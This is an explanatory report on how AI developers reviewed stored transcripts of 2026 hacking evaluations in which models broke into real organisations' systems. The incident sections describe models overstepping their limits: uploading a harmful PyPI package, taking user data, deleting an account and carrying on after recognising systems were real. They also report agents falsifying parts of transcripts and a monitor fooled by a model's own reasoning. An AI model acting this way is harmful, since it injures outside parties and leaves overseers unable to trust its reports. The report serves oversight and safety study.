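# Retrospective reviews of AI evaluation runs and outside review of dangerous-capability tests

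## How dangerous-capability tests are run and what records they leave

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack. Developers often run these evaluations before releasing a model to the public, while they are still training or testing it. The results help them decide which protections the model needs and whether to release it. In a hacking test, the model may work alone for hours on computers the testers have set up, and the testers usually store a written record of the attempt.

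In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that models in one of its hacking tests had broken out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude got into the real systems of outside organisations during tests, the earliest in April. Neither Anthropic nor the company that had built the tests noticed at the time. Searching stored records after test runs have ended, for events that nobody noticed as they happened, is called a retrospective review. How much reviewers can establish depends on how the tests work and what they record.

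### Who runs the tests

Developers run many evaluations themselves. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and has since added harder sets that measure whether a model can find unknown flaws in software. Developers also use outside companies, called testing vendors, to build or run evaluations. Anthropic says it does so because vendors offer an independent assessment and more varied test environments than it could build alone. The vendor in its three cases was Irregular, a Tel Aviv company whose clients also include OpenAI and Meta, according to Robinson (2026), who surveyed the summer's disclosures for lawyers and security staff.

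Governments also test models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for risks before models reach the public, and developers give it unusual access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute can switch off some of the filters that ship with commercial models.

Some evaluators are non-profits, chiefly METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research. METR runs its own tests and also acts as an outside reviewer, a body independent of the developer that checks the developer's tests, records or safety claims. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. An agent here is a model equipped with software that lets it act on a computer over many steps.

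### One task from prompt to score

The usual hacking exercise is a capture-the-flag task, in which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, from a target machine. In one Anthropic task, Claude played an employee of a made-up company and had to attack that company's internal systems. Prompts for these tasks set out the fictional scenario and the objective and leave the choice of method to the model. In the tests that went wrong, the prompt also described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

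An evaluation run is one attempt by one model at one task. The model writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought, and then issues a command. The test machine returns a result, such as a list of files or an error message, and the model reads it, writes more reasoning and issues the next command. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that this loop can take from a handful of steps to thousands. It stops when the model submits an answer or the run reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. A grader then marks the run as a pass or a fail. If the answer is a flag, the grader can be a simple text comparison.

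Testers usually repeat the exercise, since a model that fails once may succeed on another try. In its July 2026 evaluation, AISI had seven models attempt a challenge on two simulated networks, called cyber ranges, for a total of 122 runs.

A pass rate is easy to compare across models, but it omits nearly everything that happened during the runs. An agent that finds the flag in somebody's blog post gets the same pass as one that breaks into the target. A refusal and a run in which a tool malfunctioned both count as failures. Kirgis and colleagues point out that pass rates also hide harmful actions, since a coding agent that fails through a typing error and one that fails by deleting a whole branch of a project both score zero. One of Anthropic's incident runs ended when the session timed out, with Claude still working on the task after it had entered a real company's database. A pass rate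 would not distinguish that run from one in which the model had got stuck.

### Why testers switch safeguards off

Commercial models have several protections against misuse. Safety training makes the model inclined to refuse some requests. Classifiers, which are separate filters, detect and block dangerous activity, and the developer may also monitor use. In hacking tests, testers often turn off the classifiers. OpenAI (2026) says it does this to estimate the most a model can do. If a classifier blocks the model halfway through, the run counts as a failure, and the testers have measured the classifier instead of the model. They then risk designing protections for a weaker model than the one they have.

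Evaluators differ in how far they remove safeguards for these tests. In Anthropic's incident runs, the models kept their safety training but ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring. The company sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. OpenAI removed the classifiers and also reduced its models' tendency to refuse hacking requests. AISI switched off classifiers and gave the agents open internet access to match the conditions of a capable human attacker.

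With those layers gone, the main protection for everyone outside the test is the sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from outside systems. Anthropic says that testing this way is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". But a useful sandbox is seldom completely cut off. OpenAI's had no direct internet connection, but an internal service fetched the software packages that models needed to install, and the models found an unknown flaw in that service. Irregular's environments had live internet access because of a misconfiguration that neither it nor Anthropic knew about. AISI's sandbox separated the agents from the institute's own systems, but AISI deliberately left internet access open so that the agents could download tools.

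In follow-up tests, Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers of a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three of the incidents it first disclosed. Testers remove such classifiers to measure a model's abilities accurately, so restoring them would spoil the measurement. Limiting internet access makes a test somewhat less realistic but leaves the model's abilities intact. AISI has chosen this approach and now requires a justification each time an evaluation gets internet access.

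### What a transcript contains and leaves out

The stored record of a run is its transcript, which contains the model's written reasoning, its actions and the results it saw. Kirgis and colleagues say the full log should also include the instructions and tools the model received, and the grader's rubric and decision. The instructions and tools can be hard to reconstruct because they come from the task's author, the surrounding software and the model's developer. Without the instructions, a reader cannot tell whether an action broke the rules of the exercise.

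Transcripts can be very long. Anthropic's incident runs each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and one of them contains about 1,880 actions. During that run, the earlier material was condensed twice so that the model could continue, a step called compaction. Late in the run, the model was therefore working from different material than a person reading the transcript from the start would have. When researchers later questioned the model at many points along the transcript, its answers about whether its actions affected real systems changed abruptly after the second compaction.

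The chain of thought is the most informative part of the record but also the most likely to mislead. A model may leave out some of what drives its behaviour, and what it does write may be wrong or slanted. Anthropic treats reading the chain of thought as its main method of analysis, but calls it an imperfect tool and adds experiments that do not rely on the model's own account.

A transcript also shows only what came back to the model, so it may not show whether a stranger's computer ran the model's code or whether a company noticed the break-in. Other records fill some of these gaps. AISI discovered its incident because a security monitor flagged unusual network traffic, and staff consulted the transcripts afterwards. Transcripts are also not always accurate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that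 agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

Outsiders may have no transcripts at all. In September 2026, researchers reported that agents with apparent links to OpenAI had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki for programmers. The researchers had only the public edits to work from, and they said the agents' chains of thought would reveal much more about motive, according to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day, according to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*.

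### Monitoring, searching, investigating and reviewing

Live monitoring tracks a run as it happens so that someone can stop it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the system that OpenAI expanded after the Hugging Face incident. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

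That work includes evaluations with tools and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards behaviour that scores well. OpenAI extended the alert requirement to all tool use by its Astra model after deciding on August 7 that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported a pause in some Astra work the following day. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks on a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system and found flaws in it, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

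Live monitoring is valuable because it can detect unsanctioned activity sooner. In July, AISI had only general network monitoring. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier.

A retrospective review comes too late to prevent incidents, but it can examine runs that nobody watched. What it finds depends on its coverage, which is the share of relevant runs it searched, and its detection rate, which is the share of real incidents in those runs that the search would flag. If incidents are equally common in the searched and unsearched runs, multiplying the two gives the share of all incidents that the review should find. For example, 90% coverage with an 80% detection rate yields 72%. Kirgis and colleagues advise designing safety searches to miss as little as possible, because when real incidents are rare, people can check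 the flagged cases by hand. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and a later one about 481 million transcripts. METR (2026) also scanned its own evaluations and reported no evidence so far of agents hacking third parties.

An outside investigation tries to establish how and why a known incident happened. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's premises, received over a thousand transcripts and took no payment. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report before publication. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR wants future investigators to have wider access, including permission to run the models and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges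 independent root-cause investigations*.

Outside reviewers also assess developers' written arguments about how much risk a model poses. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the risk of harmful autonomous action by Anthropic's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR later reviewed the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026) and Anthropic's claims about models automating research (METR, 2026).

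In August Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", the Japanese outlet ITmedia reported in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* (2026). Misalignment risk is the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. METR questioned the method in its review of Anthropic's report but agreed that the risk was low, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

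### Events of 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during a test | Anthropic |
| March 12 | METR publishes its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage risk report | METR |
| April | The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July takes place | Anthropic |
| May 8 | METR publishes its review of Anthropic's claims about automated research | METR |
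| Late May | Agents begin editing the German wiki | Engadget |
| June 27 | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI staff to a hacking evaluation, which they allow to continue | OpenAI |
| July 5 | OpenAI takes its compromised package service offline | OpenAI |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes hacking evaluations | OpenAI |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's models compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | OpenAI |
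| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious internal activity | OpenAI |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its models' role | OpenAI |
| July 21–August 11 | METR and Redwood Research review OpenAI's monitoring | The Straits Times |
| July 23 | Anthropic begins its search and stops all hacking evaluations | Anthropic |
| July 25–28 | Agents in an AISI test act against real people and organisations | AISI |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three affected organisations | Anthropic |
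| July 28 | AISI detects the activity and stops the related evaluations | AISI |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses three incidents | Anthropic |
| August 4 | OpenAI reports an incident in a third-party evaluation of its models | Robinson |
| August 7 | OpenAI determines that Astra may have critical hacking abilities | Help Net Security |
| August 8 | The press reports a pause in some Astra work | The Straits Times |
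| August 14 | Anthropic publishes a risk report with a higher misalignment rating | ITmedia |
| By August 19 | OpenAI has paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks; its largest planned run remains on hold | Help Net Security |
| August | Anthropic finds transcripts that its first search missed | Anthropic |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish separate reports on the Hugging Face incident | Fortune |
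| August 31 | METR reports the first results of its own scan | METR |
| September 4 | Researchers publish their findings on the German wiki | Engadget |
| September 5 | OpenAI acknowledges the wiki incident | LBC |
| October | METR publishes its review of Anthropic's August risk report | Mowshowitz |
| October 22 | METR and Redwood Research publish a summary of their monitoring review | The Straits Times |

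## Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs and then 481 million transcripts

Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally only ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that a company-wide security drive that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those in outside companies' environments. A model could therefore break into a stranger's computer during a test without anyone at Anthropic reading the transcript. After OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, Anthropic searched its stored transcripts to see whether Claude had done anything similar.

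### From July 21 to July 30

The review began on July 23. That day staff found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and Anthropic stopped its hacking evaluations. By July 24 staff had identified three incidents across six runs. On July 27 Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations whose systems Claude had entered. Anthropic published its findings on July 30.

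By then Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the activity. Nobody had complained to Anthropic, and without the search the break-ins might have stayed unknown. The only outside party known to have reacted at the time was PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install software. Its security systems automatically removed a harmful package that Claude had uploaded, but Anthropic's account gives no sign that anyone traced the package to an AI test. Anthropic told the PyPI team about it after the review.

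Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the findings on the day they came out. Axios later corrected the story to clarify that the models had not escaped from a sealed environment. Anthropic's search therefore had to cover both escapes and runs in which a model used a connection that nobody knew was there.

### How Anthropic chose the 141,006 runs

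Anthropic limited the July search to the 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs in which, as far as it knew, Claude could have obtained internet access. This restriction makes sense because a model in a properly sealed environment cannot reach an outside company, and leaving out runs in such environments saves a lot of reading.

Limiting the search to runs where access was possible works only if the searcher knows which environments were sealed, and Anthropic had been wrong about that. A list based on how the environments were supposed to work would have left out the runs that mattered. Anthropic evidently also used some other evidence, because it found three incidents, but it did not explain how it identified runs where access was possible. It also did not say how many hacking evaluations it had run in total, so it is unclear what share of them the 141,006 runs represent.

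Anthropic used what it calls an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look and what to open instead of applying one fixed check to every file. Anthropic later said it chose this method because of the volume of transcripts and because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The agent and the staff working with it had found all three incidents by the second day. But someone who sees only what an agent has found cannot easily tell which records it never opened.

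### The four incidents

The July search uncovered three incidents, and Anthropic found another in August. All four took place in capture-the-flag tasks that Irregular had built, as SC Media also reported. In each, Claude had internet access even though the prompt stated that it did not. A single copy of Claude worked alone in every run.

**Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs).** The model had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After failing, it came across a real company with a nearly identical name, broke into that company's web application and took user data. In all four runs the model recognised that the system was real, but this never made it stop.

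In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code on PyPI, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. The model then entered one company's database, and it was preparing another upload when the session timed out.

One run involved an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend for general release. The model was still working when its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It then searched the internet for the target, scanned roughly 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application. Late in the run, it identified the name of a real company, concluded that the company was outside the exercise and stopped without prompting.

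In one run in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into a third party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model had used up its allowance of text.

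Anthropic, which had the complete transcripts, has since revised both its explanation of why the models carried on and some of the facts it reported. In July it wrote that Opus 4.7 had obtained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In a fuller account in September, it added that the model had downloaded all the users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted a user's account. On September 9 Anthropic also wrote that the research model had got into several neighbouring systems and that the harmful package had stayed on PyPI for about 90 minutes. The next day it corrected these figures to one system and less than an hour, which matched its July account. In its summary, SC Media still reports that the research model compromised several systems.

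One reason may be that the important events come late in the record. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions attacking the fictional target, as instructed, before it found the real company. The research model took more than 770 actions before it began breaking into other people's systems. A reviewer who read only the first few hundred steps of either transcript would have seen an ordinary hacking exercise. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that such events usually came hundreds of turns into a run.

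### The transcripts that the July search missed

Anthropic had been discussing an outside review with METR since July. In August, while gathering transcripts to hand over, its staff found some that the July search had not included, from runs in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic scanned them and found the January incident.

Anthropic notified the affected party and disclosed the incident on September 9, about eight months after it happened. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reported that Anthropic gave few details beyond the month and the model. Anthropic's own post describes what the model did, but not how large the missed set was or why the July search missed it.

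Anthropic probably missed the January run of Opus 4.6 in July because the transcript was not in the pool it searched. The run took place in the same vendor's test environment as the other incidents, and the model reached the internet by the same route as the research model. Anthropic recognised the research model's run as an incident in July, so it would probably have recognised the Opus 4.6 run too if the pool had included that transcript.

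In July, Anthropic described the 141,006 runs as those in which Claude "could have obtained internet access", which suggested that the list was complete. The September account describes them as the runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have done so. Anthropic did not know until August that the list had a gap, and readers of the July post could not have known for about six weeks.

Staff discovered the gap before METR had examined any of the material. Preparing records for an outsider exposed it, because they had to assemble the relevant transcripts instead of relying on what an agent had retrieved. It is hard to say whether Anthropic would have found the January run otherwise.

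### The search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic did one other check that summer, which it described on August 31. It ran automated monitors over transcripts from recent internal evaluations of pre-release models, in hacking and other subjects, to find models that had broken out of a sandbox and sandboxes with faulty settings. In evaluations that used its own sandbox software, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through to outside resources. It did find faulty settings that models had taken advantage of, but none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. Because the check covered internal evaluations, it could not show whether there had been more trouble in tests built by vendors.

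After finding the January incident, Anthropic carried out a much wider search, in three steps.

1. **Collecting the transcripts.** Anthropic put together roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July. They included every transcript from its Frontier Red Team, the group that tests its models for dangerous abilities, along with many evaluations that had nothing to do with hacking. Anthropic also added records from reinforcement learning, so the search now took in training as well as testing. The logs of subagents, which are copies of a model that another copy starts in order to hand over part of a job, went in too.

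2. **Scanning for signs of internet access.** A first scan looked through the whole collection for traces such as web addresses and public IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the open internet. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2% of the total.

3. **Reading the flagged transcripts.** Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million. People could not have done this by hand: someone reading one transcript a minute, day and night, would have needed more than 17 years.

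Anthropic reports that the search found the same four incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

This design corrected the main weakness of the July search, in which Anthropic had searched only the runs it thought could have had a connection. In the wider search, it looked for traces of a connection in the transcripts themselves. It could therefore find a run with an open connection that nobody knew about, provided that the transcript was in the collection and contained a visible trace.

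The last condition matters because the first scan excluded about 472 million transcripts, which Claude did not review. If a model used the internet without leaving an address or a similar sign in the text, its run would be among those. Such runs may be rare, since a model that attacks a machine usually has to name it somewhere, but Anthropic did not estimate how many the scan would miss.

The review by Claude could also miss an incident by accepting a model's own account of what it was doing. Models in these incidents often wrote that the systems they were attacking were simulated. Anthropic found this weakness in another monitor built on Claude, which would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's written reasoning to judge that the activity was permitted. The wider search did pick up the Mythos 5 run, but Anthropic already knew about all four incidents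 when it ran the search. Finding them again shows that the method can recognise events of that kind, but four known cases are a small test for a search of this size.

Anthropic's statement does not rule out less severe events, and its August check had already found models taking advantage of faulty sandbox settings without harming anyone outside. Anthropic did not publish a count of less severe cases from the wider search or say what severity threshold it used. It also did not say how many transcripts Claude marked as suspicious or how many of those a person read.

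### How far the findings can be relied on

There is good evidence that the incidents happened. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can follow that case, and PyPI had removed the package. Irregular has confirmed that models attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional one, and says that more than one of its customers was involved. That is consistent with the Opus 4.7 transcripts, in which Claude found user accounts inside the company's system with names that referred to a capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic suspects that other AI models had left them there.

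Anthropic also established that all the runs took place in one vendor's environments. It dated them less exactly, placing the Opus 4.6 incident in January and the earliest of the others in April. A remark in the research model's written reasoning suggests that its run was in June. Anthropic has not named the affected organisations, so outsiders cannot ask them what they found in their own logs.

Anthropic's searches could have missed other incidents, because they covered only the transcripts it collected. By its own description, these included many but not all of its evaluations outside hacking. Its count omits at least one other serious incident involving Claude. Mythos 5 also took part in AISI's July incident, which Anthropic left out of its September post. Outside testers may hold records of Claude's behaviour that a search of Anthropic's files would not find.

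Anthropic was also investigating itself. Its staff chose the records and decided what counted as serious, and Claude, a model from the same family as those being investigated, did most of the reading. Nothing suggests that Anthropic hid what it found. It volunteered the January incident and admitted that its first search had missed it. But a company and its model may share blind spots, and in the July search neither had noticed a gap.

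By September 9 Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks with an option to extend. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and may question employees, who have Anthropic's permission to share confidential information. METR can therefore look for incidents that Anthropic missed as well as study the four it found.

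## How much a search of transcripts can miss

A retrospective review misses an incident if nobody searches the run, as happened in July with Anthropic's January incident, or if the search covers the run but does not flag it. Coverage and the detection rate measure these two losses, and together they give the number of incidents a search should find:

expected finds = true incidents × coverage × detection rate

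Suppose a developer's records contain 20 incidents, and a search covers 90% of the runs and flags half of the incidents in them. It should find nine. The developer, who sees only those nine, can divide by 0.9 and then by 0.5 to estimate a total of 20, so about 11 more are probably still in the records. Without estimates of both percentages, the developer can't tell whether the nine are nearly all of the incidents or a small fraction of them.

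The formula fails when incidents are concentrated in the unsearched runs. Suppose 100,000 runs contain ten incidents, five of them in 1,000 runs from an environment that nobody knew was online. A search that leaves out those 1,000 runs covers 99% of the runs but can find at most half the incidents. Anthropic's July search had this kind of gap.

Anthropic's wider search had two stages, a scan and then a reading by Claude, and a search can miss incidents at either stage. If a scan like that passes on 95% of incidents and the reading model recognises 80% of those, the whole search detects 76%. A better reading model would not recover the 5% that the scan discarded.

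Incidents that occur in only one run are harder to find than those that span several. If reviewers have a 50% chance of recognising each bad run, and their misses are independent, they will notice an incident confined to one run half the time and an incident that spans four runs about 94% of the time. Three of Anthropic's four incidents were each confined to one run.

### Why six runs in 141,006 is not a failure rate

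In July Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of the 141,006 runs it searched. That rate, about 4 per 100,000, is not a good estimate of the chance that a hacking test goes wrong.

One reason is that the runs differed in how exposed they were. Anthropic did not say how many of them had a working internet connection. If only 1,000 did, the rate among exposed runs would be 0.6%, roughly 140 times higher. A developer planning new tests with open internet access would need the rate among exposed runs.

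The runs also had causes in common. All six used environments from one vendor, and four were attempts at the same exercise, in which the fictional target had the same name as a real company. A different name might have prevented those four bad runs, and reusing the name in other exercises might have caused more. The six runs are therefore closer to three separate observations than to six.

Finally, the six are only the runs that the search found, and there may be others among the 141,006.

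### What an empty search rules out

If a search finds no incidents in *n* runs, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It assumes that the runs are independent and that each has the same chance *p* of containing an incident, so the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs, for example, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%.

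The rule assumes that the reader would recognise every incident. If the reader would miss some, the limit rises to 3/(*n* × detection rate). At a detection rate of 50%, finding no incidents in 300 runs rules out only incident rates above 2%.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning to plan audits of benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. To rule out a flaw that affects 5% of transcripts, an auditor who detects every instance must read 59 transcripts without finding the flaw. An auditor who detects half of the instances must read 119. Both figures assume that the transcripts are independent and that someone checks each flag to remove false alarms. Many runs in one environment provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs, because a thousand clean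 runs of one exercise provide little evidence about the next exercise.

Rare incidents require very large samples. The first scan in Anthropic's wider search left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. If reviewers drew 3,000 of these at random, read them perfectly and found no incidents, the upper limit on the share with incidents would be 0.1%, or about 472,000 transcripts. If the reviewers recognised only 80% of incidents, the limit would rise to about 590,000.

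A sample of 3,000 could not rule out a number that high, though nobody has reason to think the true number is anywhere near it. To bring the limit down to 1,000 transcripts, reviewers would have to read about 1.4 million and find nothing. At one a minute without stopping, that would take 2.7 years.

Reviewers can sample more heavily where incidents are most likely, such as in hacking tests built by outside vendors. This gives a tighter limit on how many incidents they could have missed in those runs, but leaves the rest of the collection almost unexamined.

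### What it means to find known incidents again

Reviewers can also test a search by checking whether it finds incidents they already know about. Anthropic's wider search found all four of its known incidents. If a search has detection rate *d*, the chance that it finds all four is *d*⁴. This chance is below 5% when *d* is below about 47%, so the result rules out lower detection rates at the 5% level. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

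More known cases would give a firmer result. Finding 10 out of 10 would put the detection rate above 74%, and finding 29 out of 29 would put it above 90%.

Even the 47% figure is probably too optimistic, because Anthropic already knew of the four cases and its first scan looked for internet access, which they all involved. A search that does well on the cases that shaped it can still do badly on a different kind of incident. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise checking an automated reader against human judgements on transcripts that nobody used while refining it.

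Mohl and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4.6 to flag tasks that a model could pass by guessing. It detected 98% of the human-confirmed cases in the transcripts they used for development, but 44% in a separate test set. Another of their detectors improved from 53% to 70%, so development results can overstate or understate how well a detector works on new transcripts.

They calculate that estimating a detection rate with useful precision takes about 100 confirmed cases. If one transcript in ten contains a case, people must read around 1,000 transcripts to find 100. If cases were as rare as bad runs were in Anthropic's July search, people would have to read about 2.3 million.

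Reviewers can instead plant artificial incidents and count how many the search flags. Mohl and colleagues used artificial cases to develop their detectors but left them out of the final test. In some, they gave the model the correct answer and found that it often solved the task honestly anyway, leaving nothing in the transcript to detect. When they told the model to reveal that it had the answer, the detectors flagged almost every case, but models seldom reveal such things in real runs. Planted incidents can therefore make a search look more effective than it is.

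### How well AI models read transcripts

When an AI model is used to search transcripts for misbehaviour by other AI models, somebody has to check how well it searches. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model that performs poorly as an agent can still be good at this task, because looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. Published tests partly support this, but they also show that detection rates vary a great deal.

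*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), an early large test, measured only half of the problem. Nine models made 21,730 attempts at tasks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, and GPT-5 then checked transcripts against written criteria. The main analysis covered 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks and found, among other things, agents that had located a benchmark's answers online. On a fourth benchmark, the transcripts showed that the official agent software had been giving models examples from the test itself. The team had to discard the results of those runs, which had cost about $1,000.

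To validate the method, the researchers read samples of the flagged transcripts for three of the criteria. They agreed with 87% of 49 flags for one criterion, all 31 for another and 94% of 36 for the third. These percentages measure precision, the share of flags that are correct. The researchers did not measure how many cases the model had missed, because confirming a flag in a long transcript is much easier than establishing that nothing is there. Precision can be high even when the detection rate is low, since a search that raises 31 correct flags may have missed three cases or 300.

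Mohl and colleagues did measure how much their search missed. They looked for four kinds of flaw in benchmarks by having GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 score each transcript from 0 to 3. After fixing the instructions, they tested them on a separate set of transcripts, 742 of which were also graded by people. The table gives the share of confirmed flaws that each model detected, and the results when a transcript counts as flagged if either model flagged it.

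| Flaw | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Either model | Clean transcripts flagged by either model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model could get the answer without doing the task | 70% | 42% | 75% | 20% |
| The required form of the answer was unclear | 25% | 45% | 61% | 13% |
| The model could pass by guessing | 93% | 44% | 93% | 17% |
| Tools or software did not work | 74% | 17% | 78% | 17% |

The same instructions produced very different results depending on which model read the transcripts and what it was looking for. The estimates are also uncertain. For GPT-5.4 on broken tools, the 95% interval runs from 42% to 100%, because there were few confirmed cases.

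The researchers had people read some transcripts that the models had not flagged. In the transcripts that people graded for unclear answer formats, GPT-5.4 had flagged 14 of 20 confirmed flaws, or 70%. But the researchers had deliberately chosen a large share of flagged transcripts to collect more confirmed cases, so each flaw in the small unflagged sample represented many others in transcripts that nobody had read. After they weighted the results to correct for this, the detection rate fell to 25%.

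On CVE-Bench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, the models wrongly flagged almost every transcript as a possible leak of the answer, probably because looking for hidden information is part of the task. Searching hacking transcripts for real attacks is difficult for a similar reason, since an attack on a stranger's server can consist of the same commands as an attack on the practice target.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as detectors of reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the intended task. It combined eleven public datasets, and its main test used 5,021 items from six of them. The best detector judged more than 93% of items correctly. But on the two datasets in which agents use tools over many steps, the four strongest models that completed the whole test were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate, and their detection rates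 were 24.7 to 28.4 points lower.

These two datasets most resemble the transcripts of a hacking evaluation. They also differ from the others in length, format and the behaviour they contain, so the study cannot show which difference caused the decline. Quan and colleagues excluded transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens. Anthropic's incident runs, with up to 1,880 actions, were probably far longer, so the study may be weak evidence of how well a model would read them.

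Quan and colleagues also tested detectors on transcripts with the agent's written reasoning removed. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a bad transcript a higher suspicion score than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Without the reasoning, a small Qwen model's AUROC rose from 0.779 to 0.849, while a stronger model's fell from 0.977 to 0.950. The reasoning helped the stronger model and apparently distracted or misled the weaker one.

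In another version, a model first picked out suspicious passages and the stronger Qwen model judged only those. Qwen scored 0.958 when it chose the passages itself and 0.879 when a weaker model chose them. This is evidence that a weaker first stage can limit how well a stronger second stage performs, although Anthropic's first stage searched for technical traces and did not ask a model to select passages.

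### The cost of false alarms

Reviewers can usually raise the detection rate by flagging more transcripts, but then someone has to read them. Suppose a million transcripts contain ten incidents, and a search detects 90% of incidents and wrongly flags 1% of clean transcripts. It will flag nine incidents and about 10,000 clean transcripts. At ten minutes each, checking them takes nearly 1,700 hours, and a reader will see about 1,100 flagged transcripts for every real incident. A tired reader may well dismiss a real incident, which lowers the detection rate again.

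In the tests by Mohl and colleagues, a stricter rule that generally required the two models to agree greatly reduced false alarms. For broken tools, the share of clean transcripts flagged fell from 17% to 3%, but the detection rate also fell, from 78% to 10%.

Developers searching very large collections have to keep false alarms extremely rare. In Quan and colleagues' study, the detector with the fewest false alarms wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean items. At that rate, a model reading the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed for Anthropic would leave people about 200,000 false alarms to check, which would take about 140 days at one a minute without a break. Claude may have done much better, since looking for break-ins is a different task from looking for reward hacking. But at this scale, even a small false-alarm rate pushes reviewers to use stricter criteria and so miss more real cases.

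### Measuring behaviour that happens often

Log review works much better for measuring common behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues used it to study a benchmark in which models act as airline customer-service agents. They looked for tasks that nearly every model failed, asked two models whether the grading was right, and checked each task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks had errors or ambiguities. After the researchers removed these, the average score of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The researchers could measure the problem directly because errors were so common and there were only 50 tasks to check.

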